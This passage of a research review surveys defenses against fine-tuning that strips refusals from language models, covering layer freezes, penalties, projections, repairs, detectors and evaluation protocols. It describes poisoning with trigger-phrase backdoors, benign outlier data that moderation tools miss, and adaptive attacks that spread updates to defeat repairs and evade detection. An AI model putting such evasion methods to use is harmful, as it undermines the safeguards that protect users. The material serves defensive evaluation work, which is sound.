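The mixed runs always used 100 examples, so the number and fraction of harmful examples again rose together. The runs on purely harmful data help to separate the two. With the located layers frozen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91–96% of harmful prompts after training on five harmful examples alone, and 74–92% after training on a mix of five harmful examples and 95 others. This 20-fold change in the fraction affected refusals much less than going from five harmful examples to 15. If pure and mixed data are comparable, freezing the layers stops working somewhere between 10 and 15 harmful examples.

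Research on backdoors covers a much wider range of dataset sizes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They mixed the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 ordinary ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the 100-fold increase in ordinary data made little difference. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

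Ordinary data never contains the trigger, so training on it should do little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means. It might do more to counteract the general loss of refusals that plain harmful fine-tuning causes. Two earlier results for undefended Llama-2-7b-Chat weakly and indirectly support this. When Qi and colleagues trained it on 50 harmful examples alone, 80% of its answers received the worst harmfulness grade. In the AsFT experiments, 50 harmful examples among 1,000 produced only 16.4% unsafe answers. However, the two teams used different training methods and graders, so dilution is only one possible explanation for the difference.

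If the number of harmful examples largely decides the outcome, a percentage is a poor measure of what a freeze can withstand. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 0.1% contamination means ten harmful examples, and 5% means 500, which is five times the number that removed nearly all refusals from the frozen models. Lee and colleagues tested the freeze only on datasets of up to 100 examples, so their result at 5% may not hold for customers with more data.

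### Accidental and deliberate contamination

Lee and colleagues conclude that the freeze protects a customer whose data is accidentally a few percent harmful, but doesn't stop an attacker who chooses the percentage. The number of harmful examples that slip in through careless data collection doesn't depend on the defense, and may well be low enough for the freeze to work. An attacker can adjust the number to get past the defense. If five harmful examples in 100 don't work, the attacker can submit 15 or 35, and the model will still learn the ordinary task well enough to look like a normal customer's model.

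The freeze can't limit how many harmful examples the model trains on, but a filter might. If a filter caught 90% of harmful examples, an attacker would have to submit more than 100 to get more than ten past it, and the freeze might withstand the few that remained. In *GradShield*, two rounds of filtering lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 25% when 900 of 1,000 examples were harmful. Combining a filter with the freeze would work only if the filter could recognize the damaging examples, some of which look entirely harmless.

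### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Harmless datasets other than Alpaca can also weaken refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models on math problems, sentiment classification or code, and attack success rates rose. The rates rose further when the data also contained harmful examples.

A small part of the data can cause most of this damage. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier study by He and colleagues, who selected 100 harmless examples that affected the model much as harmful ones did. Training on them raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

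Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, selected harmless examples without the set of harmful ones that He and colleagues needed for comparison. They looked for outliers, which are examples with an unusually strong influence on the model during training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of these and graded its answers as Qi and colleagues had, from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The average grade was 1.18 before fine-tuning and 3.55 after training on 100 openly harmful examples instead.

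| Harmless training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 selected outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The selected outliers did about as much damage as openly harmful examples, while random examples did almost none. Two common moderation tools flagged far fewer of the outliers than of the harmful examples. The outliers may do this damage partly because harmless answers can also change the first few output tokens, on which refusals depend.

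*DataShield* (2026), however, reports that guardrails often failed after fine-tuning on randomly sampled ordinary data. That study compared sets of 1,000 examples, so the larger amount of training may explain the difference. The choice of models may also contribute.

The number of outliers also affects harmfulness, but adding more doesn't always increase it. When Guan and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 examples, of which just 1% (about 20) were outliers, it became significantly more harmful than with random data alone. When they trained on outliers only, harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and then declined. They suggest it declined because larger selections include more examples that have little to do with harmfulness.

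The other examples in the mix can also help the defender. Adding as few as five safe answers to harmful questions consistently reduced the harm from the outliers. Guan and colleagues found that explicit refusals helped more as their number increased, while adding more neutral answers sometimes made the model slightly worse. Two datasets with the same dose and harmful fraction can therefore have different effects, depending on what their harmless examples contain.

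### Testing an anchor on ordinary data

Fine-tuning on ordinary data often causes too little harm to show whether an anchor works. A test can measure an anchor's benefit only by the harm that appears in the undefended model but not in the anchored one. If an anchored model is as safe as before after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, that is little evidence for the anchor, because the undefended model in the experiments by Guan and colleagues would have passed the same test. Even training on all of Alpaca raised that model's harmfulness only from 1.18 to 1.38. SPA's test on ordinary instruction tuning has this limitation.

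Ordinary and harmful data also affect an anchor differently. When a model trains on ordinary instructions, any drop in refusals is a side effect. A freeze that blocks the usual cause may be enough, because weakening refusals another way would not lower the training loss. On openly harmful data, making compliance more probable does lower the loss, so training will keep moving the free weights in that direction for as long as they offer another route to compliance.

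Selected outliers fall between harmful and ordinary data, since they contain no harmful answers but an attacker has chosen them for the damage they do. The harmful examples in Lee and colleagues' attacks all came from one openly harmful dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Their results don't show whether a freeze that withstands five or ten of these harmful examples would also withstand a few well-chosen harmless ones.

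## Getting around penalties, projections and repairs

Penalties and projections let the weights move, unlike a freeze, but limit how far or in which directions. A provider can also repair the model after training by removing the part of the update that seems to have done the damage. These methods all assume that harmful training changes the weights or activations in a recognizable way, such as by a large amount or in a particular direction.

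### Limits on distance

A limit on how far training can move the weights may not be enough, as the two-weight model shows. In that model, the attacker wants to raise the output $w_1 + w_2$ from 0 to 1. If training has moved the weights a distance of 0.9, so that $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 0.81$, the output could still be 0, at (0.64, –0.64), or it could be 1.27, at (0.64, 0.64). A limit below 0.71 would stop the attacker from reaching 1, but it would also stop a customer whose task needs a larger change.

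Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty on the distance between the current weights and the aligned ones. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Without the penalty, harmless training on SST-2, which involves labeling film reviews as positive or negative, moved the weights by more than 2.

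Distance is therefore a poor gauge of safety. An alarm set at a distance of 1 would have gone off for the film reviews and missed the attack. But the test doesn't rule out every distance limit. It used only one penalty strength, and a penalty discourages distance without capping it, so a stricter constraint might have stopped the attack. The film-review run had no penalty, and with one, the model might have learned that task within a distance of 0.9 too.

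Lu and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy, meaning that many different weight settings can produce the same behavior. The test supports a weaker claim, that at least one harmful setting lies within 0.9 of the aligned model.

Results for Lisa, a defense that limits how far a model's weights move from the safe weights, suggest that its protection has a drawback. Both Lu and colleagues and *SLDR* tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 SST-2 examples, 10% of them harmful.

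| Study | Harmful score, no defense | Harmful score, Lisa | Task accuracy, no defense | Task accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 67.8 | 52.5 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| *SLDR* | 11.4 | 1.9 | 92.4% | 74.5% |

The two studies used different judges, and the attack did far less damage in *SLDR*, so the harmful scores aren't comparable across rows. The accuracy figures are more informative. Lisa barely lowered accuracy in one study but lowered it by 18 points in the other, so it probably restricted training much more tightly in the study where it appeared to work well.

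### Limits on direction

Some defenses try to identify the directions in which harmful training moves the weights, then block them. If there were only a few such directions, an update confined to a random direction would almost certainly miss them. Lu and colleagues therefore restricted the update of each weight matrix to

$$\Delta W = BA^\top$$

where $A$ is a random vector that stays fixed and $B$ is a vector that training can change. They repeated the attack with eight random draws of $A$, and the harmful score exceeded 65 every time. The cosine similarity between any two of the eight updates was below 0.01, so the updates were almost exactly orthogonal.

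This sounds like eight independent routes to harm, but the orthogonality follows from the design. For an input $h$, the update changes the layer's output by $B(A^\top h)$. The random vector $A$ determines how strongly each input triggers the change, and $B$ determines what the change is. The similarity between two updates is

$$\cos(\Delta W_i, \Delta W_j) = \cos(B_i, B_j)\,\cos(A_i, A_j)$$

Two random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly orthogonal, so the second factor is close to zero whatever training does to $B$. All eight runs could have learned the same $B$ in every layer, in which case a defense that constrained the output side might have stopped them all. Lu and colleagues don't compare the learned vectors. Their test shows that an attacker doesn't depend on any particular input direction, but it doesn't show that there are many different ways to make the model harmful.

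The subspace was also larger than "rank one" suggests, since training could still set all 4,096 entries of $B$ for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The paper proves that a random $A$ almost always leaves a nonzero gradient for $B$, so a small enough step will lower the harmful loss. But for a matrix of that size, this gradient is typically only about 1/64 as long as the full one, and the proof doesn't show how far training will get. The evidence that it gets far enough comes from the eight runs, none of which included a defense.

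These results matter most for defenses that block a short list of directions. AsFT, the method from Yang and colleagues, penalizes almost every direction but one, so it would have penalized all eight random updates. This amounts to limiting the update's total size, so the distance test is more relevant to AsFT, although Lu and colleagues didn't test AsFT itself.

A limit on update directions also has to allow the model to learn the customer's task. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether that is possible. They found the strongest directions in the weight change that alignment had made to a base model. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on math problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, and kept only the part of the update within those directions. As a control, they did the same with directions from a random matrix. The table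 gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, with harmfulness graded from 1 to 5.

| Share of directions kept | Math accuracy, alignment | Math accuracy, random | Harmfulness, alignment | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the update | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Full update | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

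Math ability and harmfulness rose together. The alignment directions generally raised both more than random directions did, so any training seems to be effective along them. When Ponkshe and colleagues instead removed those directions from the update, both fell together. They also found that the harmful update overlapped more with the math update than with the alignment change.

This is a problem for any projection meant to remove harm and keep the task. The evidence covers only linear subspaces, models of at most seven billion parameters and one useful task, and the attack raised harmfulness by only half a point. A different way of choosing directions could still separate harm from the task.

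A further difficulty is that an update may start out in safe directions and turn towards unsafe ones. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyzes this for harmless fine-tuning. After training for a short time $t$ by gradient descent, the weights are approximately

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 - t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 Hg$$

where $g$ is the initial gradient and $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if $g$ has no component in the directions that matter for safety, $Hg$ may have one. That component grows as $t^2$. If the loss of safety grows with the square of the displacement, it grows as $t^4$, which is the rate the paper derives.

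This is a good reason to distrust a defense that checks the direction of training only at the start. It is less of a problem if the provider applies a projection at every step, because each projection removes the unsafe component again.

### Limits on changes in activations

A defender can also penalize changes in the model's activations. In another test, Lu and colleagues penalized the distance between the current model's activations and the safe model's, across all layers. Between steps 120 and 480 of harmful training, the average distance stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Harmless training, again without a penalty, changed the activations more.

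The average distance doesn't determine how harmful the model is. But an average over all layers can stay constant while the change moves from one layer to another or turns in a more harmful direction within a layer, so constraining activations may still help. Lu and colleagues' own defense, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), also penalizes changes in activations, but only in the final hidden state and only on a few dangerous questions.

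### Anchoring the final hidden state

SBR did much better than the other defenses in the same study. The table gives averages over four tasks, with 10% harmful data and 20 passes through the data.

| Defense | Harmful score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign (constrains early output tokens) | 25.1 | 76.0 |
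| SBR | 5.7 | 78.2 |

SBR used eight stored questions in these tests, but a single question also lowered the score on SST-2 from 67.8 to about 6. SBR worked on three model families and with harmful fractions from 5% to 30% (50 to 300 examples). The highest score was 10.3, for Gemma at 30%. Lee and colleagues' freezes had failed to preserve refusals at 100 examples, although their attack and measures were different.

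Lu and colleagues also extended training to 50 passes. SBR still held, while the other defenses' scores rose above 30 within the first ten passes. With 1,000 examples and batches of 32, 50 passes take about 1,560 steps. The model processed roughly 5,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, compared with 27,000 in the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, who warn against assuming that a defense that withstands a small training budget will also withstand a larger one.

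The harmful score depended heavily on the anchor's position. With the penalty on layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 76.8. It declined gradually to 55.9 as the penalty moved up to layer 30, then dropped to 5.8 at layer 32, the last. Lu and colleagues conclude that later layers can undo whatever an earlier anchor preserves. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that training only the last two layers was enough to remove the same model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a related explanation for damage from harmless fine-tuning, finding that the model's internal representation of safety survives but changes in late layers disrupt the step that turns it into a refusal.

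Rehearsal may be a simpler explanation for much of SBR's success. By holding the final hidden state fixed on the stored questions, SBR in effect rehearses the start of eight refusals throughout training. Guan and colleagues found that adding just five safe answers to the training data reduced the harm from training on harmless outliers. Separating the two explanations would require comparing SBR with ordinary training on refusals to the same eight questions, which the paper doesn't do.

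### What the tests of SBR leave out

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an attacker who designs training data to get around the anchor, and no later test of this kind appears to have been published. For comparison, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tests its defense, PATCHER, against four categories of adaptive attack, including changes to the training settings and to the loss. Because SBR needs a provider to run the training, a customer couldn't change the loss but could choose the data and perhaps the number of passes over it.

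The closest thing to an adaptive test is a backdoor attack. Half of the harmful questions in the training data contained a trigger phrase and had harmful answers, while the other half had no trigger and had refusals. After training, the harmful score on questions with the trigger was 65.7 for the undefended model and 4.7 for SBR. This is encouraging because SBR's protection extended to these questions even though its stored questions didn't contain the trigger. However, Lu and colleagues used a standard attack and didn't adapt it to SBR.

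An adaptive test would involve searching for training data that makes other answers harmful without changing the answers to the stored questions. It would also examine whole answers, not just their openings. The attack data, the test questions and the candidate anchors all came from one collection, BeaverTails, so it is unclear how well eight anchors would cover unfamiliar kinds of harm.

Lu and colleagues argue that one anchor can protect many questions because harmful questions lie close together in the final hidden state. The average squared distance from a question about bomb-making was 2.5 for other harmful questions and 6.8 for harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs were film reviews, which have little in common with questions of any kind. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would have been a better comparison, and would also have shown whether SBR makes the model refuse too much.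 The paper's usefulness tests don't check for this, because they measure only how well the model does the customer's task.

### Removing the largest directions after training

A provider can also let training run without restriction and repair the model afterwards. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviors to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing them. If so, a repair could recover the refusals without training the model to refuse again.

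Lee and colleagues tested a repair that needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It breaks the update to each matrix into separate components:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each component responds to one input direction $v_i$, writes to one output direction $u_i$, and has a strength $\sigma_i$. The components, called singular directions, are ordered from strongest to weakest, and a rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 of them. The repair deletes the two strongest, on the guess that a few strong directions carry most of the effect of harmful training.

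The researchers trained LoRA adapters on the attention matrices for three passes, using between 5 and 100 harmful examples. The table gives refusal rates after the repair for the runs where the attack had succeeded.

| Model | Strongest one removed | Strongest two removed | Two random ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–98% | 76–100% | 0–14% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 94–100% | 100% | 0–6% |
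| OLMo-2-7B | 98–100% | 100% | 0–26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88–100% | 100% | 0–26% |

Removing two directions also restored most refusals on two other sets of harmful prompts, and it didn't make the models refuse more harmless questions than before the attack. The difference between removing these directions and removing random ones could come from the amount removed as well as from the choice of directions. On Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the two strongest directions made up about 69% of the update's squared size, and two random ones usually make up much less.

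The repair weakened when the attacker changed ordinary training settings, even though the changes weren't aimed at the repair. Lee and colleagues measured relative repair, the refusal rate after repair divided by the rate before the attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.99 to 0.74 when the adapters covered seven kinds of matrix instead of four, and to 0.35 when training on all seven also lasted eight passes instead of three.

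The next table shows what happened as training continued. The size left after repair is estimated as the update's average size multiplied by $\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the share of the update's squared size in its two strongest directions.

| Passes | Average size of update | Share in strongest two | Estimated size left after repair | Refusal after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.14 | 85% |
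| 2 | 0.32 | 55% | 0.22 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 59% | 0.30 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 60% | 0.39 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 61% | 0.44 | 34% |

The repair removed a growing share of the update, but the amount left behind also grew because the update had more than tripled in size. A provider who looked only at how concentrated the update was would have expected the repair to improve.

An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it by training the model to spread the update across many directions. Relative repair was then zero, and removing the two strongest directions still left 94–98% of the answers unsafe. The remaining update had a size of about 0.21, almost the same as after two passes of ordinary training, where the repair had restored refusal to 79%. Size therefore can't fully explain the difference, and the directions left after the attack must have been more damaging. A second adaptive attack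 was less effective, and the repair restored refusal to 72–94% in the two runs where that attack had succeeded. Lee and colleagues ran both attacks only on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Projection compared with shrinkage

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair similar to the published method Safe LoRA. The repair projects the update onto the directions in which alignment had changed the base model. At its strongest setting, it left only 8–17% of the update's size. Shrinking an update that much would by itself weaken its effect, so the researchers added a control that scaled each update down to the same size without changing its direction. The table gives refusal rates on Llama-3.1-8B.

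| Attack | Projection | Shrinkage only | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, seven kinds of matrix, five passes | 88–96% | 48–78% | 2–36% |
| Ordinary, attention matrices, three passes | 80–94% | 28–70% | 2–22% |
| Update spread over many directions | 94–98% | 94–98% | 44–78% |
| Second adaptive attack | 92–94% | 92–94% | 94–96% |

Projection worked better than plain shrinkage against the ordinary attacks, so the alignment directions contributed something, but shrinkage worked just as well against the two adaptive attacks. The random subspace is a weaker control because it left 42–46% of the update's size, several times as much as the projection did.

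Projection repaired the spread-out update that had defeated the other method, but this doesn't make it a durable defense, because the attackers had adapted to the removal of two directions and not to projection. The attacks also used only harmful data, so the repair could delete most of the update without losing anything of value. A real customer would lose some of what the model had learned from their data. Shrinking the update to zero would restore every refusal, but it would also undo all of the customer's training.

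Repairs that act on activations can create a different problem by making the model refuse harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues tried adding the original model's refusal direction back into the damaged model's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version restored refusal to only 37%. One version on Qwen2.5-14B reached 98%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the original model had refused.

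*SLDR* repairs the model by training an adapter on 100 safe answers, in the two layers where scaling the weights had the strongest positive and negative effects on refusal. On Mistral-7B, this lowered the harmful score from 49.4 to 0.1, but training the other layers instead lowered it to 0.2. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 3.2 to 0.2 with the selected layers and to 0.9 with the others. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the new training rather than the choice of layers, although the comparison didn't use equal numbers of layers.

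### Detecting failed repairs

If a provider could tell when a repair was likely to fail, it could reject the fine-tuned model. Lee and colleagues built a detector from the same singular directions. For strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and an adapter of rank $r$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\frac{\left(\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j s_j^4}$$

averaged over the attention matrices. The score is 1 if all directions are equally strong and $1/r$ if there is only one. They measured it on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and set an alarm threshold of 0.546, allowing about 5% false alarms.

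The detector easily caught the attack that spread its update over many directions, giving it a score of about 0.97. The researchers tried to make that attack harder to detect, but its score never fell below 0.80. Overall, the detector flagged only 3 of the 14 attacks that defeated the repair. Of the 11 it missed, ten were ordinary fine-tuning runs and one was the second adaptive attack. Their scores were between 0.30 and 0.37, well within the range for harmless training. The detector missed the ordinary runs because it flags spread-out updates, and theirs were as concentrated as those from harmless training.

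A provider also couldn't tell from the strengths of the directions how many to remove. In nine runs on mixed harmful and ordinary data, the smallest number that worked was one, two or four, although the measurements of the update were similar across runs. Removing four worked every time, with refusal at 98–100%. These runs used one model and a short attack on the attention matrices, the setting in which removing two had also worked well.

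A provider can check the repaired model more directly by giving it harmful prompts and reading the answers. This would have exposed all 14 failures, since Lee and colleagues identified them with the same kind of test. The check wouldn't reliably find a backdoor, because the provider doesn't know the trigger.

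## What a fair durability test must include

Several of the defenses described so far passed one team's test and failed another's because the teams gave the attacker different powers. Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by writing down a threat model before running any attack. A threat model states what attackers know, what they control and what resources they have. The anchor's test result then applies only to attackers no stronger than the threat model describes.

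### The threat model

| Item to state | Provider-run fine-tuning | Open-weight setting | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which region the anchor holds, and how | The same, plus the released weights | Crediting the anchor with protection that comes from secrecy |
| Control | The data, and perhaps the number of passes | Everything about the training | Counting an attack the provider would block, or a freeze the attacker can delete |
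| Budget | Examples per job and number of jobs | Examples, steps, tokens and computing time | Mistaking a delay for lasting protection |
| Search | Datasets, passes and repeated jobs | Also learning rates, schedules, optimizers and trainable layers | Relying on one recipe that happens to be weak |
| Required capability | How much ability the attacked model may lose | The same | Counting a broken model as a successful attack |
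| Seeds | How often each attack runs | The same | Mistaking luck for durability |
| Reported result | Worst case, average or both | The same | Hiding one attack that works among many that fail |

Knowing how the defense works helps a customer choose data, for instance when looking for examples that get around SBR's stored questions. It helps less against a plain freeze, because the provider's program sends every update into the free layers whether or not the customer knows which ones they are.

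An attacker with access to a model's weights can do more than fine-tune it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists pruning, merging the model with another, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. All of these can weaken safety, and nobody has yet studied them as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning should therefore claim resistance only to fine-tuning.

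### Seeds, averages and worst cases

If an attack succeeds in a fraction $p$ of runs, an attacker who runs it $k$ times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each run of an attack succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, an evaluator who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who runs it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success. Even three failures in a row rule out only success rates above 63% at 95% confidence. Ten failures lower that limit to 26%, and thirty lower it to about 10%.

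Most of the experiments by Lee and colleagues used three seeds. Their result for OLMo-2-13B with one trainable layer is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the model still refused at least 90% of harmful prompts in all three runs. The result would be much weaker evidence if the model had barely passed in each run.

What changes with the seed also matters. By default, Lee and colleagues changed the training examples, test prompts, starting values for the adapter and batch order with each seed. The spread between seeds then reflects both luck in training, which an attacker can exploit by keeping the best run, and measurement error from the choice of test prompts. In some comparisons they kept the same 50 test prompts throughout, which is better for estimating what an attacker could gain from repeated tries.

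Whether to report the average or the worst case depends on the claim. In their retests of RepNoise and TAR, Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns users who remove safeguards by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns anyone trying to remove them. An average over typical datasets is a reasonable test of a freeze meant to protect against accidental contamination. The evaluator needs the most harmful result within the threat model to support a claim about attackers.

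### How TamperBench searches for attacks

TamperBench, the toolkit built by Hossain and colleagues, finds worst cases systematically. For nearly every pairing of a model and an attack, the protocol has four steps:

1. Run the attack 40 times with different settings. A program called Optuna uses the results of earlier trials to choose promising settings for later ones.
2. Score each attacked model for harmfulness with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for general ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro.
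3. Discard any trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% relative to the model before the attack.
4. Report the most harmful of the remaining trials.

The search covers a thousandfold range of learning rates, step limits from 16 to 1,024, two schedules, three prompt formats and, for LoRA, four ranks. The exception is an attack on the model's input embeddings, which Hossain and colleagues ran at fixed settings because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning.

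The researchers applied nine attacks to 21 models, five of which had built-in defenses. At least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on every model. The three strongest attacks had mean scores of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81, so the choice among them mattered little on average.

The capability limit in the third step changes which attack the search selects. Without it, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B that complied with harmful requests but would have been of little help to anyone, because its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. Testing general ability on MMLU-Pro alone is a reasonable shortcut, because when its score fell by at least 10%, the scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests did too in 79–89% of cases.

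The limit has two weaknesses. It is relative to the model before the attack, so it doesn't account for damage the defense has already done. T-Vaccine had cut the accuracy of two Llama models to below the 10% expected from guessing on ten-option questions, so an attacked version could stay within the limit and still be useless. The limit is also close to the measurement error. For a model that answers 45% of 560 questions correctly, the standard error is about two percentage points, and the limit allows a drop of only 4.5 points.

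Picking the highest of 40 scores also favors trials that happened to score well on the test prompts. An evaluator can correct for this by retesting the top-scoring model on new prompts. A model that is unusually harmful because of a lucky training run should still count, because an attacker would keep it.

TamperBench uses AdamW as its optimizer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding two other optimizers to the search didn't produce a stronger LoRA attack. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 did, raising the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. But that model had no special defense, so these results don't show that AdamW is the best choice against a defense that interferes with optimization.

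The benchmark covers defenses that act before release. To test a freeze with its protocol, a provider would keep the freeze in the training program and search only over what a customer controls, including the number of harmful examples and the amount of ordinary data mixed with them.

### Comparisons that isolate the anchor

The evaluator should search for attack settings from scratch on the undefended reference, using as many trials as on the anchored model. If the evaluator tunes the attack on the anchored model and reuses those settings on the reference, the reference may look harder to attack than it is, making the anchor seem to add less than it does. Tuning only on the reference has the opposite effect. The reference must also refuse enough harmful prompts before the attack for a drop in refusals to be measurable. Lee and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B from their study because it refused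 only 16–18% of harmful prompts before any attack.

The evaluator should also confirm that the defense works under the conditions its designers described. RSN-Tune locates "safety neurons" and trains them to produce refusals, which is meant to keep a model safe during harmless fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues found no sign that it did so, either in their own version or with the original code. Their version also failed against harmful fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence about durability because that version had shown no benefit even during harmless fine-tuning.

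For a layer freeze, the control is a matched freeze. For a projection or repair, it is a norm-matched null, like the shrinkage control that Lee and colleagues used. If the repair turns an update $\Delta W$ into $P(\Delta W)$, the control is

$$\Delta W_{\text{null}} = \frac{\|P(\Delta W)\|}{\|\Delta W\|}\,\Delta W$$

If this works as well as the repair, the repair's choice of directions contributed nothing in that test.

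Controls also help identify the cause of side effects. The MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from about 40% to 8% after training with CTRL, a defense that rewrites training data to make it safer. Hossain and colleagues then trained the same model on the same data without the rewriting, and its accuracy fell in the same way. The damage therefore came from the data or the training settings rather than the rewriting.

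Finally, testers must compare the frozen weights before and after training to confirm that they are identical. AdamW usually shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient, so a program that only sets the gradient to zero can still change a "frozen" weight. Lee and colleagues confirmed that their frozen layers were identical to the originals. They also inserted the original model's activations at those layers, which changed nothing, as expected. For a penalty, the equivalent check is to measure how far the penalized quantity moved. A large drift in SBR's stored states during an attack, for example, would mean that the penalty was too weak and the attacker didn't need to find a way around it.

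### Five separate scores

Refusal and harmfulness need separate scores because neither can be calculated from the other. The two scorers used by Lee and colleagues disagreed on 9,653 answers. Most of these were safe answers without a refusal phrase, but 736 were unsafe answers that contained one, and a test that checked only for refusal phrases would have counted them as safe.

The result can also depend on the judge. Hossain and colleagues scored attacked models with two versions of StrongREJECT, one using GPT-4o-mini with written criteria and the other using a small model trained to imitate those scores. Under malicious attacks, the average harmfulness score from GPT-4o-mini was 0.85 with or without a defense called CRL. The average from the small model was 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without it, so the defense appeared to help a little.

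A harmfulness score also depends on both how often a model complies and how capably it answers. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base had nearly the same refusal rates, at 12% and 10%, but the small model's average harmfulness score was lower, at 0.76 compared with 0.84. This was mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing, rather than because it was more resistant to the attacks.

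Coherence needs its own score because a broken model can produce text that looks like a refusal. Lee and colleagues counted a refusal only if the text was reasonably predictable under the original model. This catches most gibberish, but endless repetition of "I'm sorry" is extremely predictable and passes. Repetitive text like this accounted for 1,273 of the 28,417 refusals that passed the check, and 90% of these cases came from one control condition. Also checking for repeated phrases would have caught them.

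Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model declines. A common test is XSTest, which uses prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. Attacked models usually refuse almost none of these prompts, so a low rate after an attack is not a sign of success. The score is most useful for judging a defense or repair.

A single accuracy figure can be a misleading measure of capability. TAR scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, but 22% of its answers lacked the option letter that the test required. When a judge model accepted answers in words, the score rose to 24%, still far below the 40% or more that other defended models scored. So TAR had lost some knowledge and some ability to follow instructions. Evaluators should also keep separate questions for the final test. Zloczower and colleagues disclose that they used the same 600 questions to select settings for some defenses and to report capability, which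 could make those defenses look slightly less damaging than they are.

Some researchers prefer to combine scores. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, multiply safety $S$ by capability $C$ at each point in an attack of $T$ steps and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

This "tamper resistance integral" has a maximum of 1. A model that stays safe for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. A defense that keeps a model safe but ruins its capability scores low. TAR had the lowest score of the 11 models tested, 0.145, with an average safety of 0.917 but an average capability of only 0.144.

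The separate figures are more informative than the product. Safety here is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong. TAR's score of 0.917 means it answered about 8% correctly, whereas guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. Readers also can't tell from the product whether the damage happened before the attack, which harms ordinary users, or during it, which harms only the attacker and is the aim of a self-destructing defense.

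The comparison with an undefended model is also weak. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. The gap is tiny and could come from the difference between the two Llama versions.

### The five checks

Lee and colleagues condense their own failures into five checks for any defense that relies on localization.

| Check | The result behind it |
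|---|---|
| Tell the attacker about the defense | Refusal fell to zero against both the layer freeze and the repair that removes two directions |
| Report a range of doses | The freeze on Llama-3.1-8B held at 5 harmful examples and failed by 100 |
| Score harmless prompts | One repair restored refusal to 98% but also refused 66% of harmless prompts |
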